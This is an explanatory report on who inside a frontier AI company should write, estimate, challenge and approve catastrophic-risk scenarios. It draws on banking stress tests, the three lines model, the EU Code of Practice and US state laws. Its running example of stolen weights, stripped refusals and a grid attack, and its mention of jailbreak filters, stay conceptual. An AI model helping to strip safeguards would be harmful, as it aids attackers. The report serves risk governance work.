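# Who should own catastrophic scenario analysis inside a frontier AI company

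## Scenario analysis, reverse stress tests and the three lines model

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, write scenarios of how those models could contribute to mass harm. They use the scenarios to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The results inform a company's safety framework, which is its published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. They also inform its risk reports, which set out the risks of particular models and why the company considers those risks acceptable.

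A frontier AI company has to imagine its own worst failures, and it isn't obvious who should be in charge of doing so. The engineers who know a model best tend to be the ones trying to ship it, while people with no stake in the launch tend to know less about the model and may have no power to hold it back. The decision also shouldn't wait until the technical work is finished. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found that the question of who builds and validates a risk model does not separate cleanly from the question of how to construct it.

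### Working forwards and working backwards

In one general scenario, someone steals a model's weights and uses the model to attack critical infrastructure such as a power grid. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it.

Scenario analysis means describing a specific chain of events that ends in severe harm, estimating how likely and how severe it is, and identifying which safeguards would stop it. The analyst usually works forwards from an initial event, such as the theft of a model's weights, and asks what has to happen before the thieves can seriously disrupt a power grid. They have to run the model on their own machines and remove its trained refusals of dangerous requests. The model then has to get them further into the grid's control systems than freely available tools would, and the grid operator has to fail to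 recover quickly. The analyst estimates the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the whole chain.

The analysis produces a scenario with numbers attached and a list of the points where a safeguard could break the chain of events. In this case the list has an obvious gap, because monitoring users and banning accounts only work on the company's own servers and do nothing once the weights have left the company.

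According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), AI researchers often develop the two halves of this work, scenario building and risk quantification, separately. Most structured scenario work has centred on safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

A reverse stress test starts from a disastrous outcome and works backwards to the events that could produce it. For example, an analyst might suppose that attackers relied on the company's model to cut off a region's power for two weeks, then ask how they could have gained access to it. They could have stolen the model, paid for ordinary access under a false name and got around its refusals, hijacked a legitimate customer's account, or had help from an employee. The result is a list of routes to the same disaster, including some that an analyst who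 began with theft would have missed. The list also shows which safeguards protect against several routes and which against only one.

In a more mathematical version of the reverse stress test, the analyst fixes a level of loss and searches for the most probable scenario that reaches it. This requires a space of scenarios that can be written down and a way to rank them by probability. Nobody has either for AI catastrophes, so in practice a group of people keeps asking how else the loss could happen until they run out of ideas.

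Engineers have long worked in both directions. Jackson and colleagues point to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a US government study of nuclear power plants that made the first large-scale use of event tree and fault tree diagrams. An event tree starts with a trigger, such as a loss of coolant, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the damaged reactor core and works back through the combinations of component failure and human error that could have caused it.

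Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, made an early attempt to bring such techniques to AI developers, borrowing from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. Their version of scenario analysis was broader than the one above. Staff would pick a few driving forces, such as the number of competing companies or the direction of regulation, combine them into possible futures and discuss the risks in each. They also suggested a variant for emergencies, in which a group lists worst cases, such as a leaked model, traces the harms that would follow and drafts a response plan. For backward reasoning, they recommended the fishbone method, in which the group writes the undesired event at the head of a fish-shaped diagram, draws categories of cause as the bones, and keeps asking how each might occur until the answers stop being useful. A group that forgets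 a category misses every cause in it, and the diagram is poorly suited to showing feedback loops such as competition between developers.

At least one developer already works backwards from a set of catastrophic outcomes in its safety framework, with one or more threat scenarios for each. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review, quotes this framework. The reviewers accepted that the company models risk in every domain it names, but gave it only 50% on the criterion that covers publishing those models. They asked for more detail on the causal pathways so that outside experts could scrutinise them.

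### Why judgement settles so much

A bank can estimate its losses from card fraud using years of claims, and it will see in its accounts within months if the estimate is wrong. An AI company can't correct its estimates of catastrophic risk this way because, as Koessler and Schuett observed, these catastrophes have never happened before and most likely won't happen twice.

Records of lesser incidents help only a little in analyzing catastrophic scenarios. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may overrepresent incidents that drew public attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones. The paper also finds that many safeguards are too new to have a track record under real conditions. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) write in *Dark Speculation* that analysts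 have not anticipated many of the risks, so the list of possible catastrophes is incomplete before anyone assigns probabilities.

Companies do have plenty of data about their models, mostly from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. But Ziosi and colleagues caution that a capability is not a risk, and that there is little guidance on how to use test results in a broader risk estimate. In the grid example, a good evaluation would help assess the step where the model helps the thieves get into the control systems, but it would be of little help in estimating how likely the theft is or how fast the operator recovers.

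An invented example shows how much analysts' judgements can change the estimate. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of theft of the model in the coming year at 10%, the chance that the thieves get it running without its refusals at 90%, the chance that it then gets them into the grid's control systems at 20%, and the chance that the operator fails to restore power quickly at 25%. The product is 0.45%, or about 1 in 220. A second analyst agrees about the two middle steps but has more confidence in the company's new security measures and in the grid operator, and so puts theft at 2% and a failed recovery at 5%. The product is then about 1 in 5,600, which is twenty-five times lower. Both analysts have been honest, and there is no series of past cases to show which of them is closer.

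Jackson and colleagues report that experts disagree about both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the values of their key parameters, and that there are few methods for assigning probabilities to the scenarios. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no consensus on what that is.

A 2026 banking exercise gives a rough measure of how much freedom the author of a scenario has. ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) covers 110 banks. Each had to devise a geopolitical scenario that would cut its core capital ratio, a measure of its cushion against losses, by at least three percentage points. The scenarios included wars, sanctions, energy shortages and cyberattacks, and about a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East. The size of the economic shocks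 also varied widely.

Some of that spread is legitimate, because banks hold different loans and a bank with a safer portfolio needs a deeper recession to lose the same amount of capital. But the supervisor warned that an implausibly severe scenario can also mean that a bank's models respond too weakly to shocks. It was more critical of the remedies that banks assumed. Some expected to keep expanding their balance sheets during the crisis, and many planned similar rescue measures, which would work less well if every bank tried them at once.

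These banks also had guidance that an AI company lacks. ECB Banking Supervision considered past crises when it chose the three-point target. Over the last 15 to 20 years, when EU banking sectors lost capital in a given year, the median loss was around 2.25 to 2.5 points. The ECB also barred banks from counting on government support beyond what governments had already approved. An AI company writing a scenario about stolen weights has no comparable history to help it choose the scenario's ending, and it will often decide for itself how much help to expect from the grid operator or the police. That freedom allows softening, in which someone makes a scenario milder, less likely or narrower for reasons other than evidence. Softening the grid example would take changes to two inputs, and a reasonable expert might defend each change.

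### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide risk work using the three lines model. The people who run the business are the first line, the second line advises and challenges them, and internal audit is the third. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's standard-setting body, maintains the model and published a new version on 8 July 2026. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026), the new version is written mainly for boards. It keeps the basic structure of the 2020 version, which explains how the lines relate to one another and to the board.

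In the IIA's 2020 account, the people whose work creates a risk remain responsible for managing it. Second-line staff bring specialist knowledge and challenge, but they are part of management and "never fully independent" of it, whatever their reporting lines. Internal audit is independent: it answers to the board, has unrestricted access to people and data, and stays out of management decisions. It does not give assurance on anything it was recently responsible for. The board sits above all three lines, and external auditors and other outside reviewers are separate from them.

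Carrying the model over to an AI company gives roughly the following.

| Role | In a bank | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| First line: runs the business and manages its risks | Lending and trading desks and their managers | Research leads, engineers and product managers, up to the executives who answer for research and product |
| Second line: advises and challenges | Risk function under a chief risk officer; compliance | A risk team with its own senior head; lawyers and compliance staff who advise without deciding |
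| Third line: checks that risk management works as described | Internal audit, reporting to the board | Internal audit, which a young research company may first have to create |

The bank column is fairly settled because a trader and a risk officer do visibly different jobs. The AI column is not settled, because one team can do both kinds of work. A safety research team might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, build the filters that catch what gets through, and then test whether the finished model is dangerous. The training and filtering are first-line work, while the testing looks like second-line challenge. When that team writes the stolen-weights scenario, it has to estimate how easily thieves could undo its own training. Nobody else in the company is likely to know more about that or to have a greater stake in the answer.

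The security team has the same problem. It designs and runs the controls that protect the weights, and it is also the natural team to examine how those controls would fail. The governance commentator Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, uses information security as an example of a function that fits both lines. He complains that the 2026 text describes second-line roles as providing "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge" without giving examples, so half the company might qualify. He doubts that the model now changes any decision a board would make. The wording is less new than Marks suggests, since the 2020 paper used nearly the same phrase, but his point about the boundary applies to both versions. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reads the revision as keeping the second line separate enough from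 the first to notice patterns and emerging risks. That aim is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much separation is enough.

The 2020 text deals with the overlap by treating the lines as roles, not departments. A single team, or even one person, may hold both first- and second-line roles, so an organisation chart can't show who is independent of what. The company has to check, for each scenario, whether the person estimating a safeguard's strength also built it or has to defend it to a superior.

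### The candidates and how to compare them

Catastrophic scenario analysis could plausibly have any of five owners. Product and research teams could write the scenarios while developing a model. A second-line risk function, which assesses and challenges risks but does not build or sell the product, could own the work, as could internal audit. So could a board committee, a group of directors who oversee a subject such as safety, risk or audit. Or the company could assign the work to external evaluators, insurers or a government body. Four criteria help in comparing these options: independence, technical access, authority and incentives.

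The owner's independence depends on whether people who would prefer a milder scenario can apply pressure through the owner's reporting line, pay or promotion. A risk officer whom the head of product can fire has little independence, whatever the job title.

Technical access means being able to see the information a scenario depends on and talk to the staff who can explain it. For a scenario in which model weights are stolen, that information includes where the copies are stored, who can reach them, and how the model performs with its refusals removed. A company has reason to limit this access, because each person who knows how the weights are protected is another person a thief could approach.

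Authority is the power to make the company take a scenario into account. At a minimum, the owner can keep a scenario on the record when an executive dislikes it. With more authority, the owner can require a response from the team whose safeguard looks weak, or delay a release until that team responds. Challenge, meaning critical review that can get a scenario changed, depends on authority as much as on expertise.

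Incentives are what the owner gains or loses from a scenario's content, even when nobody is applying pressure. A researcher who reports directly to the board may still hope for a launch because they hold shares in the company, and an outside evaluator whom management doesn't control may still want next year's contract. Incentives can also encourage an owner to overstate the danger. A risk team whose budget grows with the perceived danger has a reason to extend the scenario's two-week blackout to a month.

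## Dividing ownership into separate jobs

A company can divide scenario analysis among several owners rather than give all of it to one of these five candidates. The work includes at least seven jobs: commissioning a scenario, supplying the technical facts, writing it, estimating its likelihood and harm, challenging it, approving it, and auditing the process. These jobs require different strengths, so a team poorly suited to one may be the only sensible choice for another.

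### The seven jobs

The first job is commissioning the scenario. The commissioner picks the harm to study, sets the deadline and gets engineers to make time for it. This job needs the most authority, because the most useful scenarios often concern something a team would rather leave alone. Problems arise when the commissioner also supplies the facts. A head of security who commissions a scenario about stolen weights and provides the data for it will tend to ask about outside hackers, because the company logs their attempts. An employee who already has permission to copy the weights leaves less of a trace in those logs, so theft by an insider may not occur to anyone.

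The engineers who built the system usually supply the facts, because they have the technical access. They shouldn't write the scenario alone, because they will treat their own assumptions as background facts. For example, an engineer who believes that nobody could copy the weights without setting off an alarm will probably begin the scenario with the alarm going off. A separate writer can ask when someone last tested the alarm.

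For the writer, independence matters most, because reviewers can argue with a step that is on the page but may never notice a route to disaster that the writer left out to keep a manager happy. If the writer also estimates the scenario's likelihood, weeks spent making the chain of events coherent may make it seem more probable to them than it would to a newcomer. Or the writer may already know what number the company would accept, and add an obstacle to the story to reach it.

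Incentives do the most damage during estimation. In the grid example, two honest analysts produced estimates that differed by a factor of twenty-five, so an analyst who owns company shares can settle on the milder figure without lying or even noticing the choice. An estimator who also serves as the challenger is unlikely to catch this, because they have already found the reasoning convincing.

A challenger needs authority above all, since a company can ignore an expert who has none. If the challenger also approves the scenario, they may never record their objections. Someone who has to sign the document by a deadline has a strong incentive to settle disagreements with the writer in private, and the board then sees an approved scenario with no sign that anyone doubted it.

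Approving a scenario means accepting it as a fair basis for judging the safeguards. This decision is separate from approving the model's release, but companies will be tempted to combine them because the same executives make both. An approver who wants the release can then get it by asking for a milder scenario, which is much easier than building a better safeguard. Because this job carries authority, the approver's incentives deserve the closest scrutiny. An approver who later audits the process would have to judge whether their own approval was justified, which is why the IIA keeps internal auditors from auditing anything they recently ran.

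The auditor checks whether everyone did the other jobs as described, including whether anyone lowered an estimate just before a release date. Independence matters most in this job. The next scenario is commissioned soon after the audit of the last one, and auditors who choose its subject will later have to judge their own choice.

When the work is split, each hand-over loses some detail and reveals the company's defences to more people. A company with forty staff can't find seven suitable people for every scenario, but it can let one person hold jobs that don't directly follow each other. For example, the executive who commissions a scenario can also approve it.

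### Separating writers from estimators

Carpenter and colleagues propose that the people who write catastrophic scenarios be independent of the people who estimate how likely and costly each scenario is. They adapt their procedure from a US exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from an invented terrorist attack. In the adapted version, an agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes one detailed story. A community of underwriters, who are experienced in pricing risks, then estimates how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. The agency combines their answers with estimates for events that have happened, publishes the result alongside the story, and then writes another story.

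The calculation behind this comes from insurance. Let λ (lambda) stand for how many times a year analysts expect a type of catastrophe, and ξ (xi) for the average loss when it happens. Then:

expected yearly loss = (λ × ξ for observed catastrophes) + (λ × ξ for imagined catastrophes)

The sum leaves out catastrophes that nobody has imagined, and each new story moves one of them into the second term. An analyst who works from history alone counts only a fraction π of the imagined risks. That analyst's estimate is off by (π − 1) × λ × ξ, so it is too low whenever π is below 1. If the stolen-weights scenario has the first analyst's probability of about 0.45% a year and the blackout would cost $10 billion, the scenario adds $45 million a year to the expected loss. With π at 0.2, the analyst who works from history counts only $9 million of that.

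This shows why it pays to write scenarios at all. The argument for separating the jobs appears when Carpenter and colleagues ask what happens if a writer gets carried away. They imagine an anxious writer who describes destruction on an enormous scale, and calmer underwriters who respond by marking down its frequency. The separation improves the estimate if

|∂λ/∂β| > λ(previous) / R

where β is the size of the exaggeration and R is the number of rounds so far. The left side is how sharply the underwriters cut the frequency as the story becomes more exaggerated. The right side is how much each extra dollar of imagined loss would add to the running average if they kept the frequency from the round before. An exaggerated story does the most harm early on, when R is small and there are few other stories to dilute it.

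The paper prints this condition without the absolute-value bars and defines the slope on the left as negative, so the inequality could never hold as printed. Even with the bars, the two sides are in different units, so the formula works better as a sketch of the argument than for calculation.

Suppose a writer turns the $10 billion blackout into a $40 billion one. If the estimators kept the old frequency, the scenario's expected loss would rise from $45 million to $180 million a year. To cancel the exaggeration, they would have to cut the frequency to a quarter, from about 1 in 220 to about 1 in 890. Estimators who didn't write the scenario are probably more willing to do that.

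The case for independence rests on that last judgement, which is plausible, but the model doesn't prove it. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the two groups are independent and that the underwriters are good at marking down wild stories. The inequality would not change if the same people did both jobs equally well. In their abstract, Carpenter and colleagues nevertheless present the value of independence as something their analysis reveals.

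The model also assumes that underwriters' errors in judging a loss average zero and are unrelated to its true size, so they make the estimate noisier without pushing it up or down. This looks doubtful inside a single company, where the writer and the estimators may own the same shares and know the same launch date. If they all lean towards the milder figure, adding more estimators reduces the noise but still leaves the estimate too low.

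Another assumption is that each story contains everything an estimator needs. A full account of the stolen-weights scenario would include details of the company's defences, which the security team won't want to circulate, so the estimators will have to ask questions and will lose some independence by doing so. Carpenter and colleagues want writing and estimating to inform each other over many rounds, although their model leaves out this interaction. After a few rounds, a writer will know which stories the estimators take seriously and may stop writing the others.

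The argument for separating scenario writing from estimation concerns exaggerated risks, and it works less well for softened ones. An estimator can give a wild scenario a low probability, but can't give any probability to a scenario that nobody wrote. If a writer under pressure shortens the blackout from two weeks to two days, the estimators will assess a two-day blackout. The paper acknowledges that writers may lean towards "underdramatic events", and it suggests diverse teams and audits of how they generate scenarios. A company that separates the two jobs should also let its estimators send back a scenario that is too mild, or ask for one that is missing.

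### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has unusually detailed rules on who does risk work inside an AI company. Its safety and security chapter, available in English in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to providers of the most advanced models. Under Measure 2.2, a company that signs the Code must develop scenarios for each systemic risk it identifies, and their number and level of detail must be "appropriate". CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that every provider must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

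Under later measures, the company builds its risk models on these scenarios and estimates the probability and severity of harm, although a verbal score such as "moderate" is enough. Measure 2.2 doesn't specify who should write the scenarios.

Measure 8.1 comes closer to an answer by dividing responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. The Code presumes that a company has met the measure if it assigns those roles as shown below. The third column gives the closest match from the list of seven jobs, which the Code itself doesn't use.

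| Role in Measure 8.1 | Who holds it | Closest jobs | Lighter version for small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body | Commissioning, and possibly approving | One board member |
| Ownership | Executives who also run research or product development, and managers below them | Supplying facts | No change |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or product development | Writing, estimating and challenging | An executive with this task, but no bar on also running research or product development |
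| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | Auditing | Periodic assessment by the board |

The support and monitoring role matters most for scenario analysis. It covers the company's risk processes, "including conducting risk assessments", and the executive who holds it "must not also be responsible" for core business activities such as research and product development. In the Code, developing scenarios is part of identifying risks, the first step of a full assessment. The natural reading is that scenario analysis belongs under an executive who isn't responsible for product releases, so a head of product who led the work on stolen weights would break the rule.

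The bar is one of the conditions for the presumption, so a company could still divide the work differently and try to show that its arrangement suits its structure. The executives in the ownership role also manage the company's risk assessment processes, which gives a head of research some basis for claiming ownership of the scenarios. The bar restricts what the risk executive runs but not whom that executive reports to. A chief executive who is impatient to launch could set the risk executive's bonus, and the company would still meet the condition.

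The Code also does little to separate jobs within the support and monitoring role. One risk officer's team could write a scenario, estimate its risk and review its own work. Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, but the measure doesn't specify who in the company decides this. The company's report to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement unit, must describe how the company decided to proceed.

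Measure 8.2 requires a company's management bodies to oversee the resources that go to people with these roles, including staff, money, computing power and "access to information and knowledge". A risk officer could cite this to seek technical access when the security team won't explain how it protects the weights. Measure 8.3, on risk culture, comes closest to dealing with softening. It requires companies to take steps so that people in these roles have a "reasoned and balanced approach" to risk. Signs of a healthy culture include open challenge of decisions, enough independence and the right incentives for an unbiased assessment, and anonymous surveys in which staff feel comfortable raising concerns. These are only examples, so a company that lacks one hasn't necessarily broken the measure.

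The lighter rules apply to small and medium-sized enterprises and to small mid-caps, the EU's term for companies just above that size. A firm with three executives may have to let the head of research assess the risks. But a company's size is a poor guide to what its models can do, and the person who assesses the risks may be the one who most wants to launch.

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta isn't on the list, and CSET noted in 2025 that it had refused to sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a signatory can withdraw at any time. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act, the law behind the Code, and must explain how its measures do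 so, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It may also get more requests for information and access to its models.

The Commission's powers to enforce these parts of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also have a model withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) says officials prefer to hold technical discussions with companies before using the formal powers.

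The AI Office soon used those powers. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked providers of the most advanced models extra questions about their systemic-risk obligations. By October, following cyberattacks by AI systems, the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about the risks of their models, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

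The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, so an inquiry could well examine who conducts the risk assessments. Any fine would rest on a broader duty in the Act, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't require them to have a risk officer.

### Rules for banks

Bank supervisors have been writing rules for governing stress tests for much longer. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets global banking standards, published its *Stress testing principles* in 2018. Under these principles, banks should document who is responsible at each stage, including developing and approving scenarios, validating models and challenging results, and specify what the second line of defence and internal audit do. The principles let each bank choose the people.

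The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on institutions' stress testing* (2018) give the board more responsibility. The board approves the stress testing programme and monitors how it works, and its members should be able to challenge the choice of scenarios and the main modelling assumptions. People who didn't design or run the programme should play a key role in reviewing it.

The UK's rules on reverse stress testing are narrower but firmer. A bank has to identify what would make its business plan unviable, assess how likely that is, and act if the risk of failure is unacceptably high. Its senior management or governing body must review and approve both the design and the results at least once a year. Approving the design is valuable because a board can't learn much from the results about routes to failure that the bank never tested.

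The EU Code is stricter than these bank rules about which executive may do the assessment, but looser about approval. Under Measure 8.1, a board committee oversees the risk process but does not have to approve scenarios or their design. Neither the Code nor the bank rules require companies to separate the people who write scenarios from those who make the estimates, as Carpenter and colleagues propose. Banking supervisors expect independent validation of the models used to estimate a scenario's losses, which partly substitutes for that separation.

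Bank supervisors also have more companies to compare. The ECB could compare scenarios from 110 banks to find any that seemed too mild. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to its obligations, according to their statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. With so few companies, and no agreed method for modelling catastrophic risks, the AI Office will find it harder to recognise an outlier, so it has to rely more on each company's internal division of labour.

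### California and New York

US state laws are much less specific about who does the work. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and reviewing those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The framework must also cover the internal governance practices that ensure the company does these things. Each developer must give employees an anonymous channel for reporting dangers and update its officers and directors on those reports at least every quarter.

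New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Like that law, the amended act requires developers to describe their internal governance.

Neither law requires a second-line risk function, a board committee or internal audit. A company could probably meet the governance requirement by publishing and following a framework in which the head of product writes, estimates and approves every scenario.

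Publication does make such an arrangement easier to criticise. Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the framework named a risk officer as the owner of scenario analysis, the company would find it hard to move the work quietly to a product team. The EU Code requires less openness, since signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only under limited conditions, as CSET points out. Outsiders may therefore learn more about who owns scenario analysis from the framework a company publishes for California than from the fuller one it sends to the AI Office.

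## Product and research teams as owners

A young company may give all seven jobs to its first line, the product and research teams, by default. Those teams already include the people who understand a new model, and the company has hired nobody else to do the work. The arrangement has more merit than its obvious conflict of interest suggests.

### The case for the first line

Scenarios depend heavily on knowledge that people in AI companies never write down. The researchers who trained a model to refuse dangerous requests have watched earlier refusals fail, so they have a rough sense of how much work thieves would need to remove the model's refusals. The engineers who run the servers know about backup copies of the weights that everyone else has forgotten. An outsider would have to suspect that such things exist before asking about them.

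First-line staff also know about models the company hasn't released yet. The stolen-weights scenario needs an assumption about how well a model can break into a grid's control systems, and that assumption should be about the model that will be on the company's servers next spring. Research leads have seen that model's early results, and product managers know which tools they plan to connect it to. A risk officer may not learn either until a few weeks before the launch, when it is hard to redesign anything.

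The people who build safeguards can also fix the problems they find while writing scenarios. An engineer who notices that a forgotten backup has no alarm can add one that afternoon, whereas an author outside the team has to file a finding and wait for an engineer to get to it.

Larger repairs need many teams. Karnofsky (2026), who led the drafting of version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* what it took to make the company's models harder to jailbreak, or trick into answering requests they should refuse. Staff had to build filters into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap and up to date, and deal with complaints about harmless requests that were blocked. They also had to decide which customers could have exemptions and get partners who sold the models elsewhere to run the same filters. Someone writing a scenario without knowing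 about the exemptions would wrongly assume that the filters cover every customer.

Engineers may also take the analysis more seriously if their own team owns it. If a risk team writes the scenario, engineers can treat it as the risk team's problem and do the minimum. Karnofsky warns that when staff find a required safeguard unreasonable, they may work to meet its letter and lose sight of its purpose. An engineer who has worked out how to steal the weights is easier to convince that someone else could. Some researchers also join AI companies because they fear a catastrophe, and they may be harder on their own model than a career risk officer would be.

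Writing a report can also change behaviour. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, and produced a report for its board and the public on why it believed it had met its own standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, recalls that collecting everything in one place made it much easier for the company to see its biggest remaining weaknesses. He also recalls that when someone later proposed loosening a filter, colleagues would often point out that they'd have to explain the change in the next update. This is one insider's recollection, and he advised on the policy but didn't build the filters. So his account supports involving the first line closely, but is weaker evidence on whether the first line should be in charge.

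The difficulty is that the same knowledge lets these teams make a scenario milder in ways that nobody else can detect.

### How a scenario gets softer

Softening rarely requires a false statement. It can happen in at least seven ways, starting before anyone has written a word.

The simplest way for a product or research team to skew the analysis is to leave out a scenario, such as one in which an employee copies the model weights. A document that covers only theft by outside hackers will look complete to readers who haven't thought of insiders.

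A team that writes the scenario can also lower the estimate by defining the scenario narrowly. Suppose that half of the first analyst's 10% chance of theft came from employees and contractors. If the team defines the thief as "an external attacker", the chance of theft drops to 5% and the estimate for the whole chain halves, even though the title still describes the scenario as one about stolen weights. Definitions like this can be unclear without anyone intending it, and a company that leaves them unclear can later choose whichever reading suits the launch. Karnofsky reports that some people at Anthropic believed its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others believed it didn't cover sophisticated insiders at all. He thought the first goal was unrealistic in the time available and the second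 was probably achievable even without some of the controls the company had added.

The third way is to lower the severity. If the blackout's cost is proportional to its length, an author who cuts it from two weeks to two days reduces the cost about sevenfold. The effect can be larger because safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophic harm. A two-day blackout may fall below the company's definition of a catastrophe, which would take the scenario off the list.

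Discounting the likelihood is harder to spot when the author spreads the discount across the chain. Reducing each of the first analyst's four figures (10%, 90%, 20% and 25%) by a fifth gives 8%, 72%, 16% and 20%. Few reviewers would argue over any one of those changes, but together they cut the product from 0.45% to about 0.18%, a drop of nearly 60%.

The author can also assume that safeguards work. If an alarm on the servers would stop nine thefts in ten, it cuts the original estimate to 0.045%. If nobody has tested the alarm and it would really stop only half of them, the right figure is 0.225%, five times higher. Adding a second safeguard makes the error worse. Two alarms that each catch 90% of thefts catch 99% between them only if their failures are unrelated, and an employee who can switch off one alarm can often switch off the other. The engineers who built the alarms are the most likely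 to know this, but they also have the strongest incentive to overlook it.

After the scenario's probability has been estimated, someone can still change the threshold for acting on it. A company that has promised to act on any scenario with a yearly chance above 0.3% would have to act on the original estimate of 0.45%, but it could avoid this by raising the threshold to 0.5%.

Finally, a team can finish its analysis too late. Even an honest and severe scenario is harder to act on a week after the launch, when the company already has contracts, paying customers and a public announcement to consider. Someone can cause this delay by asking for one more study, without disputing the findings.

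These methods are easy to combine. If an analyst considers only outside thieves, cuts each figure by a fifth and assumes the untested alarm is 90% effective, the estimate falls from the first analyst's 1 in 220 to about 1 in 10,900 (0.009%), and each change can be reasonably defended.

### Deliberate softening and motivated reasoning

Unlike an author who deliberately softens a scenario while believing the danger is greater, someone engaged in motivated reasoning sincerely believes what they write. They want a mild answer, so they examine alarming evidence closely and accept reassuring evidence with little scrutiny.

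A team can greatly reduce its chance of reporting a high figure without lying. Suppose its estimate has an even chance of landing above the level that would delay a launch. If the team treats high and low estimates alike, it will report a high figure half the time. If it rechecks every high estimate for mistakes but accepts every low one, it will report a high figure only a quarter of the time, assuming each new estimate is independent of the earlier ones. If it allows itself a second recheck when the first also comes out high, that falls to an eighth. Every calculation may have been careful, and rechecking a surprising result is good practice. The bias comes entirely from rechecking only the high estimates.

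Whether an author is lying or self-deceived affects which remedies can work. A colleague may notice a lie and report it through the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires, but a researcher who has talked herself into a lower number has done nothing to report. The threat of punishment may deter liars, but it will have little effect on authors who think they're right. Outsiders also usually can't tell the two apart, because the finished documents look the same.

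Analysts who have worked only in years without a disaster may write scenarios that are too mild, even when they have nothing to gain from doing so. Giving the work to someone with no stake in the launch won't correct that.

### Who gains from a severe finding

In a hypothetical example with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, a severe finding would force a company to delay a model at a cost of $1bn. Work done during the delay would cut the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points.

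Suppose a delay costs the company $1bn and lowers the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The expected gain to the public is $5bn, which far exceeds the cost of the delay. The company is worth $500bn and the disaster would wipe it out, so its own expected gain is $0.5bn, half of what the delay costs it.

The employee who writes the scenario holds $5m of the company's shares. Delaying the launch protects 0.1% of that, or $5,000, but costs the employee a $50,000 bonus that depended on the launch date. Cancelling the bonus scheme would help but wouldn't quite solve the problem, because the delay also costs the company $1bn, or 0.2% of its value, which takes about $10,000 off the employee's shares. Employee shares are supposed to make staff think like owners, but in this case the owners are also better off without the delay.

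The pattern holds for other figures. A delay that costs C and lowers the chance of disaster by Δp is worthwhile for anyone who would lose L in the disaster if

Δp × L > C

With L at $5 trillion for the public, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance by more than 0.02 percentage points. With L at $500bn for the company, the threshold is 0.2 points. For any finding where the reduction falls between those thresholds, the public should want the delay, but a company considering only its own value should not.

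Giving the job to an employee with no shares and no bonus removes the author's conflict of interest but not the company's. The executives who read the scenario still face a net loss of $0.5bn if they act on it. They can hire a different author next time, or give this one less time and access to fewer engineers.

The teams could get out of this difficulty without softening their estimate much. If the estimated benefit of the delay falls from 0.1 points to just under 0.02, the delay looks wasteful even from the public's point of view. That is a change by a factor of about five, while the two honest analysts of the grid scenario differed by a factor of twenty-five.

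Real people also care about their reputations, their consciences and their own survival, so the author may have far more at stake than $5,000. The company may fear lawsuits and fines. But the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $0.6bn for a company with $20bn in revenue. The expected fine would exceed the $0.5bn the company saves by ignoring the finding only if the company thought it had more than an 83% chance of having to pay.

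### Bank staff and mild stress tests

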